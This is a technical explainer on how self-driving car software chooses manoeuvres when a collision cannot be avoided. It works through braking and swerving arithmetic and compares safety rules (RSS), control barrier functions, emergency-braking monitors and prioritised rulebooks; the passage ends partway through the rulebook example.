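# How self-driving vehicles choose when some harm cannot be avoided: safety rules, planners, learned models and their combinations

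## When a collision becomes unavoidable and what the vehicle can still choose

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. The software can almost always avoid hitting anything. Occasionally it cannot, for example when a child runs out from behind a parked van, or a lorry pulls across a junction, and too little road remains to stop in. An *unavoidable collision* is one that no action still available to the vehicle can prevent. The vehicle is still moving and its software is still sending commands to the brakes and steering, so somebody has to work out in advance what those commands should be.

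A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 came close to this situation. An empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV. The child was nine, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport safety board. Braking did not prevent the collision, but Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that it cut the car's speed from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) at contact. The child stood up and walked to the pavement with minor injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

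### The software between the sensors and the brakes

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Perception uses cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to identify the objects around the car and their speeds. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. The planner compares candidate trajectories, each a path and the speed along it, and picks one. A controller converts the trajectory into commands that actuators apply to the steering, throttle and brakes. Newer *end-to-end driving models* replace most of this chain with a single neural network that maps sensor input directly to a trajectory or a control command.

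Some vehicles also carry a *safety layer*, which checks the planner's command and can restrict or replace it. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) mentions a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories produced by the company's learned model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks them against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as "a hard backstop" if one of them risks a collision. That makes sense as long as a better trajectory exists, but Waymo does not explain what the layer does when every candidate risks a collision.

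A planner's *horizon* is how far into the future it looks when it judges an action. If the horizon is too short, the planner can steer the car into danger without detecting it. A car at 50 km/h that takes 0.3 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about two seconds to stop, so a planner with a one-second horizon could fail to detect a collision until it was too late to stop. A longer horizon takes more computing and relies more on predictions of what other people will do.

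Most planners choose among trajectories with a *cost function*, which gives each candidate a single number, and pick the one with the lowest. The number is usually a weighted sum of several concerns, and the weights matter a great deal in an emergency. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which a car at 5 m/s has an obstacle one metre ahead. Its cost function has four terms, for closeness to the obstacle, stability, departure from the desired speed and steering effort. With all four weights equal, the lowest-cost response is no braking and 53 per cent of maximum steering. Doubling the weight on the obstacle and cutting the weights on speed and steering effort changes the lowest-cost response to full steering with 35 per cent of maximum braking. The car and the obstacle are the same in both cases, so the engineer who sets the weights in effect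 chooses the manoeuvre in advance.

The alternative is to take safety out of the sum and make it a *hard constraint*, a condition that a plan must meet. The planner first discards every trajectory that ends in a collision, then picks the one with the lowest sum from the rest, so no amount of comfort or saved time can outweigh a collision. But if every trajectory ends in a collision, the planning problem is *infeasible* and the planner has nothing left to choose from. The constraint also doesn't distinguish between hitting someone at 15 km/h and hitting them at 50 km/h, because both violate it.

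In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist who has also worked on self-driving cars in industry, argues that a weighted sum makes safety one more goal to trade off and hides the tradeoff in a single score. She also argues that when no option satisfies a hard constraint, the planner can only report that no solution exists, even though the vehicle still has to act. In her example, a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the car can either brake and perhaps hit them or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming car.

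A planner can fail to find a feasible trajectory even when the collision is avoidable. Gharavi and colleagues tested their planner on a real electric car, with a stationary obstacle that appeared suddenly in its path. In the hardest run the car was travelling at 7 m/s (25 km/h), 1.4 s from the obstacle, and clearing it required 95 per cent of the sideways movement that full steering could produce. The main planner, which re-optimises the trajectory every fifth of a second, found no feasible solution, but the car got round with the help of a manoeuvre from a much cruder backup, which steers as hard as the car allows. The main planner failed partly because such planners normally start their search from the previous plan, and a plan made before the obstacle appeared is a poor place to start. The test was run at low speed on a campus field, and the shortage of computing time would be worse on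 a faster road.

### Inevitable collision states

Robotics has an exact term for the point of no return. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an *inevitable collision state* as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), writes the set of all such states as

X_ric = { x(0) : for every control sequence u there is a time t > 0 with x(t) in X_obs }

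where x(t) is the vehicle's state (position, speed, heading and so on) at time t and X_obs is the set of states in which it is touching an obstacle. His illustration is a vehicle doing 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The region grows with the square of speed, because stopping distance does.

That definition requires every control sequence to lead to some collision, but not necessarily the same one. A car can be in an inevitable collision state when it could miss either the pedestrian or the oncoming car, but not both, so it still has a choice to make. Even when only one collision is possible, the vehicle can usually still choose the speed and angle of impact.

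LaValle reports no practical way to determine accurately whether a real car is in such a state, and any approximate answer rests on assumptions about what everyone else will do. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares three warning measures that make different assumptions. One assumes that both vehicles hold their speed and heading. Another assumes that the car can evade while the others carry on as they were. The third assumes that the other vehicle does the worst thing it can while the car responds as well as it can. At the same moment, a collision can look avoidable under one assumption and unavoidable under another. For their own benchmark, Yan and colleagues use information that a car in traffic doesn't have, the trajectories that the other vehicles went on to drive. They call a collision unavoidable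 if an optimiser finds no path that avoids those vehicles.

In a later article on self-driving cars for *ERCIM News*, Fraichard explains that assuming the worst of every road user eventually leaves the vehicle with no safe trajectory. A worst-case model gives each road user the set of all positions they could reach, and those sets grow with time until they cover the whole road. The usual alternative is to assign probabilities to where people will be. That describes the real world better, but then the planner can only minimise the risk of collision, and nobody can formally guarantee that none will happen.

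### A pedestrian 15 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) down a street with lanes 3 m wide. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars on the right and stops in the middle of the car's lane, 15 m ahead. Another car is approaching in the left lane, also at 50 km/h. The software takes 0.3 s to detect the pedestrian and get the brakes working, and the tyres can deliver at most 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. The delay is an assumption, while the grip figure matches the strongest braking that *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of learned driving models, allows for when it labels a collision unavoidable.

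During the delay the car covers v₀t = 4.2 m at full speed, which leaves 10.8 m for braking. The speed at which it reaches the pedestrian follows from

v² = v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t)

where v₀ is the initial speed, a the deceleration, d the distance to the pedestrian and t the delay. Here that gives 192.9 − 173.3 = 19.6, so v is 4.4 m/s, or about 16 km/h. (A negative result would mean that the car stops in time.) Braking in a straight line therefore still hits the pedestrian, although the car has by then lost about nine tenths of its kinetic energy.

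The result is touchy. The car needs 16.2 m to stop and has 15, so small changes in the assumptions decide whether braking alone can prevent the collision at all:

| Assumption changed | Outcome of full braking in a straight line |
|---|---|
| None (delay 0.3 s, grip 8 m/s²) | Hits at about 16 km/h |
| Delay 0.2 s | Stops just under 20 cm short |
| Delay 0.5 s | Hits at about 29 km/h |
| Grip 9 m/s² | Stops about 10 cm short |
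| Grip 6 m/s² | Hits at about 29 km/h |

At 40 km/h, the car could also have stopped with about 4 m to spare. Its software cannot estimate grip to within 1 m/s² on every patch of road, so near the boundary it cannot reliably determine which row of the table applies.

Now suppose that the car steers without braking. It reaches the pedestrian 0.78 s after the delay ends, and a constant sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² over that time moves it ½ × 8 × 0.78² = 2.4 m to the left. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the pedestrian takes up 0.6 m, the car needs to move only 1.2 m to get past. But that shift puts it 0.6 m into the left lane, where the side of an oncoming car of the same width would be. A car in a full swerve is also still sliding left at over 6 m/s when it draws level with the pedestrian. It needs another 0.78 s to cancel that motion, by which time it has moved nearly 5 m to the left.

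Braking and steering also draw on the same grip. Engineers describe this limit with a *friction circle*. The square of the braking acceleration plus the square of the sideways acceleration cannot exceed the square of the limit, here 8 m/s². If the car uses 4.8 m/s² to steer, it has 6.4 m/s² left for braking, because 4.8² + 6.4² = 8². With that split, the car draws level with the pedestrian after about one second, going forward at about 27 km/h. It has moved 2.5 m sideways, slightly more than with steering alone, because slowing down gives it more time to move across. This calculation treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction instantly. A real car has to turn first and will do somewhat worse.

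Two responses frame the decision:

- **Option A** is to brake in a straight line and hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h.
- **Option B** is to swerve left, miss the pedestrian and risk a head-on crash with the oncoming car.

Steering right would help little, since a car that hit the parked cars could still slide into the pedestrian or push a parked car into the pedestrian. With A, some collision is almost certain, but it would be slow. With B, there might be no injuries if the other driver brakes or pulls aside, but if the cars collide, their closing speed could approach 100 km/h. Whether the car is in an inevitable collision state therefore depends on how the other driver reacts in the next second.

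Without the oncoming car, B would be much better. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a truck blocking a T-junction and varied the car's speed, the time left and the road friction over 1,880 runs. Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81 per cent of cases, and the mean speed of the remaining impact was 9.0 km/h, against 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. The percentages won't apply to other streets because they come from simplified models of one junction, but they suggest that a car that always brakes in a straight line would have some collisions that steering would avoid.

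### How this differs from the trolley problem

People often compare such cases to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Like the two tracks, A and B put different people in danger. But the bystander knows who will die on each track, while the car's software has to estimate the grip and the probability that the oncoming driver reacts, and guess which way the pedestrian will move. An error in any of these can reverse the ranking of A and B.

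The vehicle also has limited time to decide, whereas a philosopher can give the bystander any amount of time to think. In option A, the impact comes about a second and a half after the pedestrian appears. A planner that updates every fifth of a second, like the one Gharavi and colleagues tested, can plan about seven times before then. It may run out of time before it finds the best manoeuvre, but it can also revise its plan if the pedestrian jumps back.

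Unlike the tram, whose speed never changes, a car can nearly always slow down somewhat. Waymo says its taxi hit the child in the Santa Monica crash at under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human driver would have done so at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. If both brake at 8 m/s², the taxi would have to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to produce that difference. The comparison deserves some caution because Waymo is assessing its own car, but simple arithmetic shows that a fraction of a second changes the impact speed a lot at these distances.

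### What to ask of a method

A method for handling these moments has to limit harm, and the number of collisions is a poor measure of that. A method that always chooses an option certain to hit a pedestrian may still injure fewer people, and less badly, than one that chooses an option with a lower chance of a collision but worse possible injuries. A better measure is *risk*, which is calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible collision by its *severity*, meaning how bad the injury or damage would be, and adding up the results.

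It also matters what engineers can prove about the method before the car goes on the road. Absolute safety is impossible in traffic, so Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". One weaker guarantee he describes is *passive motion safety*, which means that if a collision does happen, the vehicle will be at rest. If every moving object met this guarantee, there would be no collisions. Option A fails this test because the car is still moving at 16 km/h. It would have passed with a delay of 0.2 s, and any such proof is only as reliable as the figures for delay and grip it uses.

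Nebot and Berrio Perez regard the range of possible driving situations as effectively unbounded, which makes it impractical to write a rule for each. Models that learn by copying human drivers also have difficulty with unusual emergencies, because the training data contains few examples and the humans in them often respond inconsistently. A method can therefore handle the pedestrian at 15 m very well and still fail to produce a sensible response when a mattress falls off the lorry in front.

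## Short-horizon safety rules: safe distances and required responses

One way to keep a car out of an inevitable collision state is to keep enough distance that it can always stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) turns this idea into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS needs only the current positions and speeds of the road users and a few assumed limits on how they accelerate and brake, so its horizon is roughly the time a car takes to stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each of its safety rules as a condition that the car can check instantly, paired with a response that prevents a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds.

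Like Fraichard, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give up on absolute safety, since the only way to rule out being hit by a neighbouring car is to stay in the car park. They turn instead to the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS is their mathematical interpretation of that duty, and it starts from five rules:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
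2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you and that you cannot take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, for instance, a car with a green light must still brake, if it has room, for a car stuck in the junction. The fourth rule concerns road users hidden from view.

### The safe following distance

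The first rule leads to a formula for the gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case the lead car brakes as hard as it can, and the following car takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up during that time. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate during it, b_min is the least it will brake afterwards, and b_max is the most the front car is assumed to brake.

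Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Following car, response time at its original speed | 10 m |
| Following car, extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m |
| Following car, braking from 21 m/s | 36.75 m |
| Lead car, braking from 20 m/s | −25 m |
| **Safe gap** | **22 m** |

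The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions. Hasuo quotes another set of values, with a response time of 0.3 s and braking of only 4 m/s² for the following car, which gives a gap of 34 m at the same speed. If the following car assumed nothing about the lead car's brakes, it would have to treat that car as stationary and stay 47 m back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally at such distances. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what a driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else.

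The guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions is wrong. If the lead car in the example braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a following car that was 22 m behind and did only the minimum that RSS requires would hit it at about 28 km/h.

### From a breached distance to a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation *dangerous* when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and they then require a *proper response* from each car. During the response time, the following car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the gap is too short. The lead car must not brake harder than b_max.

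The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction along the journey:

1. The following car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe, the cars cannot touch, because they would have to be dangerously close first.
3. At the moment when the gap is about to become too short, it is still as long as the formula demands, which is exactly the room that the proper response needs in the worst case. The following car therefore gets back to a safe gap, or to a standstill, without a collision.
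4. If the gap is safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap and the argument returns to step 1.

Hasuo's version of the proof shows that, because the lead car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the following car stops. The formula therefore only has to compare stopping points.

The same reasoning gives a lateral safe distance, which leaves a small margin between the cars. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars are travelling side by side, neither may keep drifting towards the other. If they are approaching head-on in the same lane, both must brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collisions could occur if every road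 user complied, a result they call "utopia".

Hasuo compares this to a contract. Each vehicle relies on the others to behave responsibly and owes them the same. The proof excludes anything the contract doesn't cover, such as a comet suddenly stopping the lead car. He considers it unrealistic to expect zero accidents, because human drivers will not always behave responsibly.

### One road user at a time

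RSS lets a self-driving car check each nearby car separately. Each check sets a limit, either a maximum acceleration or a minimum braking rate, and the car satisfies all of these limits by obeying the strictest.

This saves a lot of computing. With ten road users who could each do three different things, separate checks have to cover 30 possibilities, while a planner that considered every combination would face 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. It also makes the proof possible, because the induction above covers two cars at a time and would not extend to many cars if the responses could conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a lead car also had to speed up a little whenever a car approached fast from behind, it would sometimes have to both accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

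The drawback is that the car does not take account of collisions between other people. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, object that a driver who brakes repeatedly for no good reason may cause the car behind to do the same and a third car to run into it. They analyse RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the version they use, an agent who refrains from refraining from something does it. They conclude that a car with no duty to refrain from helping to cause an accident is permitted to help cause it. A later version of their work, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), repeats that RSS needs refining on this point. Their conclusion about permission depends on how they translate RSS into logic, but the braking example is convincing without it.

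### What a theorem prover has checked

A person can easily miss a case in a proof like this, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They modelled two cars whose software repeatedly chooses an acceleration, and proved that the cars never collide if they start at a safe distance and respond properly. When one car follows another, the proof relies on showing that the rear car's stopping point stays behind the lead car's throughout the drive. They proved the head-on case in a similar way.

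They also proved that these are the shortest safe distances. If the cars start any closer, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. The proof carries over to controllers that they translate into Python by a verified method, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

All of this concerns motion along the lane. Strauss and Mitsch left the rules for sideways motion to future work, because a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping and their argument doesn't transfer directly. Their model also assumes that cars brake exactly as commanded, and it leaves out tyre friction. The machine-checked part of RSS therefore covers straight-line braking on a road with known grip, but not yet swerving.

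### When somebody breaks the rules

The fifth rule deals with a road user who does not respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make it precise in three steps.

The first step is to make a *naive prediction* that the other road user will keep the same acceleration, so a braking car will keep braking until it stops and then stay stopped.

Next they define an *evasive manoeuvre* as a movement planned over a set number of seconds that avoids a collision with the other road user if the naive prediction is right and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. To be *legal*, the manoeuvre must begin with accelerations that respect the proper response to everyone else nearby, and must stay within fixed limits on sideways acceleration, forward acceleration and braking.

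Finally, if the other road user has failed to respond properly, the self-driving car must make a legal evasive manoeuvre if one exists. For example, if a car from the next lane keeps moving across, the self-driving car could either brake or move away, as long as it doesn't move into the path of a third vehicle.

If no legal manoeuvre exists, the car no longer has a duty to evade and continues the basic proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not rank the collisions that are still possible. Their definitions do not include the speed of impact, the number of people involved or whether the car is about to hit a pedestrian or a lorry.

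Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left rules 4 and 5 out of their analysis as too vague to formalise. That is a little overstated for rule 5, since the definitions above are exact, but they use positions and accelerations, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas deliberately keep out of their logic. The definitions are also narrower than the rule's wording, because they impose a duty to evade only if the other party has broken the rules, while rule 5 applies whenever a car can avoid an accident.

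If rule 1 is that a car ought to ensure that it never hits anyone from behind, then a car that cannot avoid doing so has an obligation it cannot meet, and engineers cannot design a controller to meet it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore rewrite the rule so that the car must refrain from deliberately causing such a collision, where an act is deliberate only if the alternative was possible. Once a collision is certain, the car satisfies the rule whatever it does. This makes the logic consistent, but it gives engineers no guidance when the car can still choose between a slow impact and a fast one.

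Deontic logic can do better because it can derive new duties after an old one is broken. In another of their examples, a car ought to stay behind a slower vehicle, but if it pulls out to overtake anyway, it then has a duty to return to its lane. Someone must assign a value to each possible future before such a duty can be derived, and RSS has no such values for collisions.

### The pedestrian at 15 metres

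RSS treats pedestrians much like vehicles, with different parameters and a judgement about who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give priority to pedestrians on a typical residential street and to cars on roads where drivers don't expect people to run off the pavement. A pedestrian standing still might set off in any direction, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle around the pedestrian. In their example, the pedestrian accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second before responding, then brakes at the same rate, which gives a radius of 50 cm.

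At 50 km/h, a car with a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time and braking of 8 m/s² needs 17.4 m to stop in the worst case. Its safe distance is therefore about 18 m, but the pedestrian steps out at 15 m, so the situation is dangerous as soon as the car can detect them. The induction has to start from a safe distance, so it gives no guarantee in this case.

On a residential street, the proper response is to brake (option A), but RSS only requires the car to brake at b_min or harder. If b_min is 6 m/s², the car complies whether it brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h or brakes at 6 m/s² and hits them at about 29 km/h. It would also comply if it accelerated during the response time and hit them at 32 km/h.

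On a road where cars have priority, the definitions let a car drive normally when someone without priority enters its path, unless the car has a legal evasive manoeuvre. An evasive manoeuvre has to prevent the collision, so braking that only softens it doesn't qualify. Read literally, the definitions then don't require the car to brake for a pedestrian it can't avoid hitting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would hardly want that, and any sensible planner would brake anyway, but for reasons outside RSS.

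Option B, the swerve, fails if the oncoming car is close. With the same response time and acceleration, and both cars braking at 6 m/s², the safe head-on distance between them is about 44 m. If they are closer than that, our car must keep a safe lateral distance. The gap between the sides of the two cars is 1.2 m, and our car needs all of it to clear the pedestrian, so no swerve can both miss the pedestrian and leave the required lateral margin.

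If the left lane is empty, the car may swerve into it, but only within the limits on a legal manoeuvre. Even with almost full braking, the car (treated as a point, as before) needs a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s² to get past the pedestrian. If regulators set the sideways limit below that, with ordinary lane changes in mind, the swerve would be illegal even though the lane is empty. Similarly, with grip of 9 m/s² the car could just stop in time, but if the braking limit b_max is 8 m/s², that stop is not a legal evasive manoeuvre, because drivers behind are entitled to assume that nobody brakes that hard.

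RSS therefore selects option A when the oncoming car is near, and many people would agree with that choice. It rules out B because B would endanger somebody else. It would still rule out B if A meant hitting the pedestrian at 50 km/h and B meant scraping the side of the oncoming car.

### Fault and harm

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold road users responsible for an accident if they did not respond properly beforehand. They sometimes call the moment when a situation becomes dangerous the "blame time". Hasuo considers this way of assigning responsibility one of the attractions of RSS, because manufacturers' liabilities are currently unclear and a clear boundary would help them. However, a car could meet its responsibilities under RSS and still injure people more badly than it had to, as the pedestrian example shows.

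Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that their approach is useful and verifiable. A car that tried to guard against everything would block traffic and confuse human drivers, for example by refusing to change lanes until it found a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust. They also worry that an action that looks innocent now could lead several seconds later to an accident that is the car's own fault. Engineers cannot examine every such chain of events in advance, and the induction makes this unnecessary. The safe distances also prevent many emergencies, and the fifth rule requires a car to compensate for other people's mistakes when it can.

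RSS is a good answer for normal driving. A rule that engineers can prove and regulators can inspect is worth having even if it covers only part of the problem. But RSS doesn't cover what to do once the safe distance is gone, and extending it to weigh harm in those cases would be hard. To decide between hitting the pedestrian and risking the oncoming car, a planner has to consider both together, and the RSS proof is simple because it considers them one at a time.

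RSS usually permits a range of responses, so a planner can choose the least harmful of them without changing the safety proof. For instance, it can brake at 8 m/s² when 6 m/s² would be enough to comply. This does not help when RSS forbids the least harmful action.

### Control barrier functions

In RSS, a car drives freely until the gap is too short and then has to brake. *Control barrier functions* apply the correction more gradually. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive when the car is safe and negative when it is not, and the software then has to keep

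dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the car starts out safe and can always satisfy this condition, h never becomes negative. At each step, the software takes the planner's command and looks for the closest command that satisfies the condition. Since it checks a single instant and not a whole trajectory, it can do this many times a second.

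For the pedestrian, a natural choice of h is the remaining distance minus the braking distance. When the brakes begin to work, the car has 10.8 m left and needs 12.1 m to stop, so h is already about −1.2 m. With γ at 1 per second, the condition requires the car to brake at 8.7 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver, so the problem is infeasible.

Engineers usually deal with this by relaxing the constraint. They add a *slack variable* δ, so that the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ, and the software minimises the squared change to the planner's command plus a penalty p times δ². The problem now always has a solution, but the guarantee is lost and the result depends on p. If the planner wanted to hold its speed, the software would brake at that instant at the full 8 m/s² with p at 10, at 6.5 m/s² with p at 1, and at only 2 m/s² with p at 0.1. Engineers therefore have good reason to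 make p very large, because a small p penalises departing from the planner's command more heavily than violating the constraint.

If the pedestrian and the oncoming car each have a constraint with its own slack, and both constraints cannot be met, the software violates whichever adds the smaller penalty. Making one penalty large is therefore not enough to determine the choice, which depends on both. The slack measures how much faster the self-driving car is losing its safety margin than the condition allows. It has no connection with injury unless the engineer builds one into the penalties.

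### Emergency-braking monitors

A monitor whose only response is full braking never has this difficulty. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a safety layer for a research vehicle in Munich. The layer has its own lidar and a small computer, and it can apply the brakes but not steer.

The main system sends the monitor its planned path. From this the monitor works out the strip of road that the car's body will pass over, including the outward swing of its corners in a bend, and discards everything that the lidar detects outside it. Two kinds of evidence can trigger the brakes:

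- **Something is in the way.** An object occupies the part of the strip that the car needs for reacting and braking, in two scans in a row. The monitor uses this test in the first few scans, before it has a reliable estimate of how the object is moving.
- **Time is running out.** The monitor predicts that the object will still be in the strip when the car arrives, and the last chance to brake is about to pass or the necessary braking already equals or exceeds what the car can deliver. This has to hold for three scans in a row.

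A combined score covers cases in which neither kind of evidence is conclusive alone. The second test still applies when braking can no longer prevent the collision, so the monitor brakes fully and at least reduces the speed of impact. Pan and colleagues mention an older design, by Kaempchen and colleagues, that triggers only when no physically possible trajectory avoids the collision, so its braking can only soften the impact.

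The shape of the strip affected whether the car stopped in time. In simulations at up to 30 km/h, Pan and colleagues placed an obstacle at the outer edge of the car's path. Their monitor detected it every time, and the car stopped before hitting it. With a simpler four-sided zone, the monitor also detected the obstacle every time, but too late to prevent a collision in 36 per cent of the trials.

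The monitor's braking decisions were much better for cars ahead than for people crossing. Among collisions that prompt braking could have prevented, it failed to order braking in 75 of 140,292 cases when a lead vehicle braked, but in 24 per cent of cases when a pedestrian-sized target crossed the path. Pan and colleagues tuned it to avoid unnecessary emergency stops, and it ordered them in only 1.1 per cent of the crossing trials that would have ended without a collision anyway. They expect the main system to handle most crossings before the monitor has to act. When the monitor did order braking for a crossing target, it did so on average 0.35 s before the collision would have happened. The simulated brakes take 0.2 s to start working and more time to build up force, so many of these orders must have come too late to reduce speed much.

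For the pedestrian at 15 m, the monitor would choose option A, its only option, although 50 km/h is well above the speeds that Pan and colleagues tested. They call a crossing collision unavoidable if it still happens when the car brakes at the first scan in which the target overlaps its path. By that definition, 93,840 of the 200,000 crossing trials were unavoidable. It is unclear how much the monitor helps in such cases, because Pan and colleagues exclude them from the detection rate and report no impact speeds.

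## Ranked rules: choosing the least serious violation

When a car cannot obey all its rules at once, a planner that uses *minimum-violation planning* looks for the trajectory that breaks the least important rules, and breaks them as little as possible. This gives it a way to rank the collisions that are still possible, whereas RSS does not rank them and the Munich monitor can only brake.

Rules also conflict in ordinary driving. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore. One official handbook advises drivers to leave one metre when passing a parked car, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. A driver stuck behind a badly parked car on a narrow road with such a line must either wait or break one of the two rules.

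In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues wrote a robot's rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. They modelled the robot's surroundings as a finite set of regions with permitted moves between them. Each rule carries a reward, and the planner looks for the route that earns the highest total reward from the rules it satisfies. It finds this route in a single search instead of trying every subset of the rules.

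This works less well in an emergency. A route either satisfies a rule or doesn't, so hitting a pedestrian at 16 km/h loses the same reward as hitting them at 50 km/h. The rewards also add up. If avoiding a collision is worth 10 and three minor rules are worth 4 each, the planner will choose a route that causes the collision but satisfies the minor rules over one that avoids it but breaks them. Engineers can prevent that by making each reward larger than all the lower ones combined, but slow and fast impacts will still lose the same reward.

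### What a rulebook is

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues address both problems with a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described the method as the one its cars used.

Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0. Zero means the outcome complies fully, and a larger number means a worse violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car's. Censi and colleagues want engineers to think about what the car should do when it has to break a rule, so their rule against hitting people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. For the pedestrian at 15 m, braking at either 8 or 6 m/s² was acceptable under RSS. Under the energy rule, braking at 8 m/s² is better,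 because the car hits the pedestrian at 16 km/h instead of 29 km/h, and the faster impact has about three times the energy.

The order of priority is a *preorder*. One rule may rank above another, two rules may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable, which means that nobody has decided between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

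x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a more important one. If this is true but the reverse is not, x is strictly better. If neither is true, the rulebook does not rank x and y. The comparison uses only the order of the numbers within each rule, so nobody has to decide how many centimetres outside the lane are as bad as 1 km/h of impact speed.

Both of the usual ways to combine goals are special cases:

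- **Strict ranking.** If engineers put all the rules in a single line, the comparison becomes *lexicographic*, like alphabetical order. A rule counts only when the outcomes tie exactly on every rule above it.
- **Weighted sum.** Engineers may merge two rules of equal rank into one, for example a·r₁ + b·r₂ with positive weights a and b. If they merge every rule this way, they get an ordinary cost function.

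Until someone merges them, two rules of equal rank behave just like incomparable rules, because doing better on one can't make up for doing worse on the other.

Censi and colleagues write that when every outcome is terrible, the car must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option". A rulebook never leaves the car without a permitted trajectory, because it compares trajectories and has no hard constraints. Its strict preferences also cannot form a cycle, so any finite list of trajectories contains at least one that no other beats.

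### Options A and B in a small rulebook

Suppose four rules apply to the case of the pedestrian at 15 m. Two incomparable rules forbid collisions, one with pedestrians and the other with vehicles. A rule to stay in the lane and a rule to keep 1 m clear of everyone rank below both. In option A, the car brakes fully in a straight line. In the gentlest version of option B, which is the one used here, the car brakes almost fully and steers just enough to miss the pedestrian, passing them at about 18 km/h.

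| Rule and measure | A | B, oncoming car passes clear | B, cars collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian collision (impact speed) | 16 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle collision (closing speed) | 0 | 0 | about 68 km/h |
| Lane keeping (distance over the line) | 0 | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Clearance (shortfall from 1 m) | 1 m | almost 1 m | 1 m |

If the planner predicts that the oncoming car will pass clear, it chooses B. B does worse than A only on lane keeping and better on the pedestrian rule, which ranks higher.

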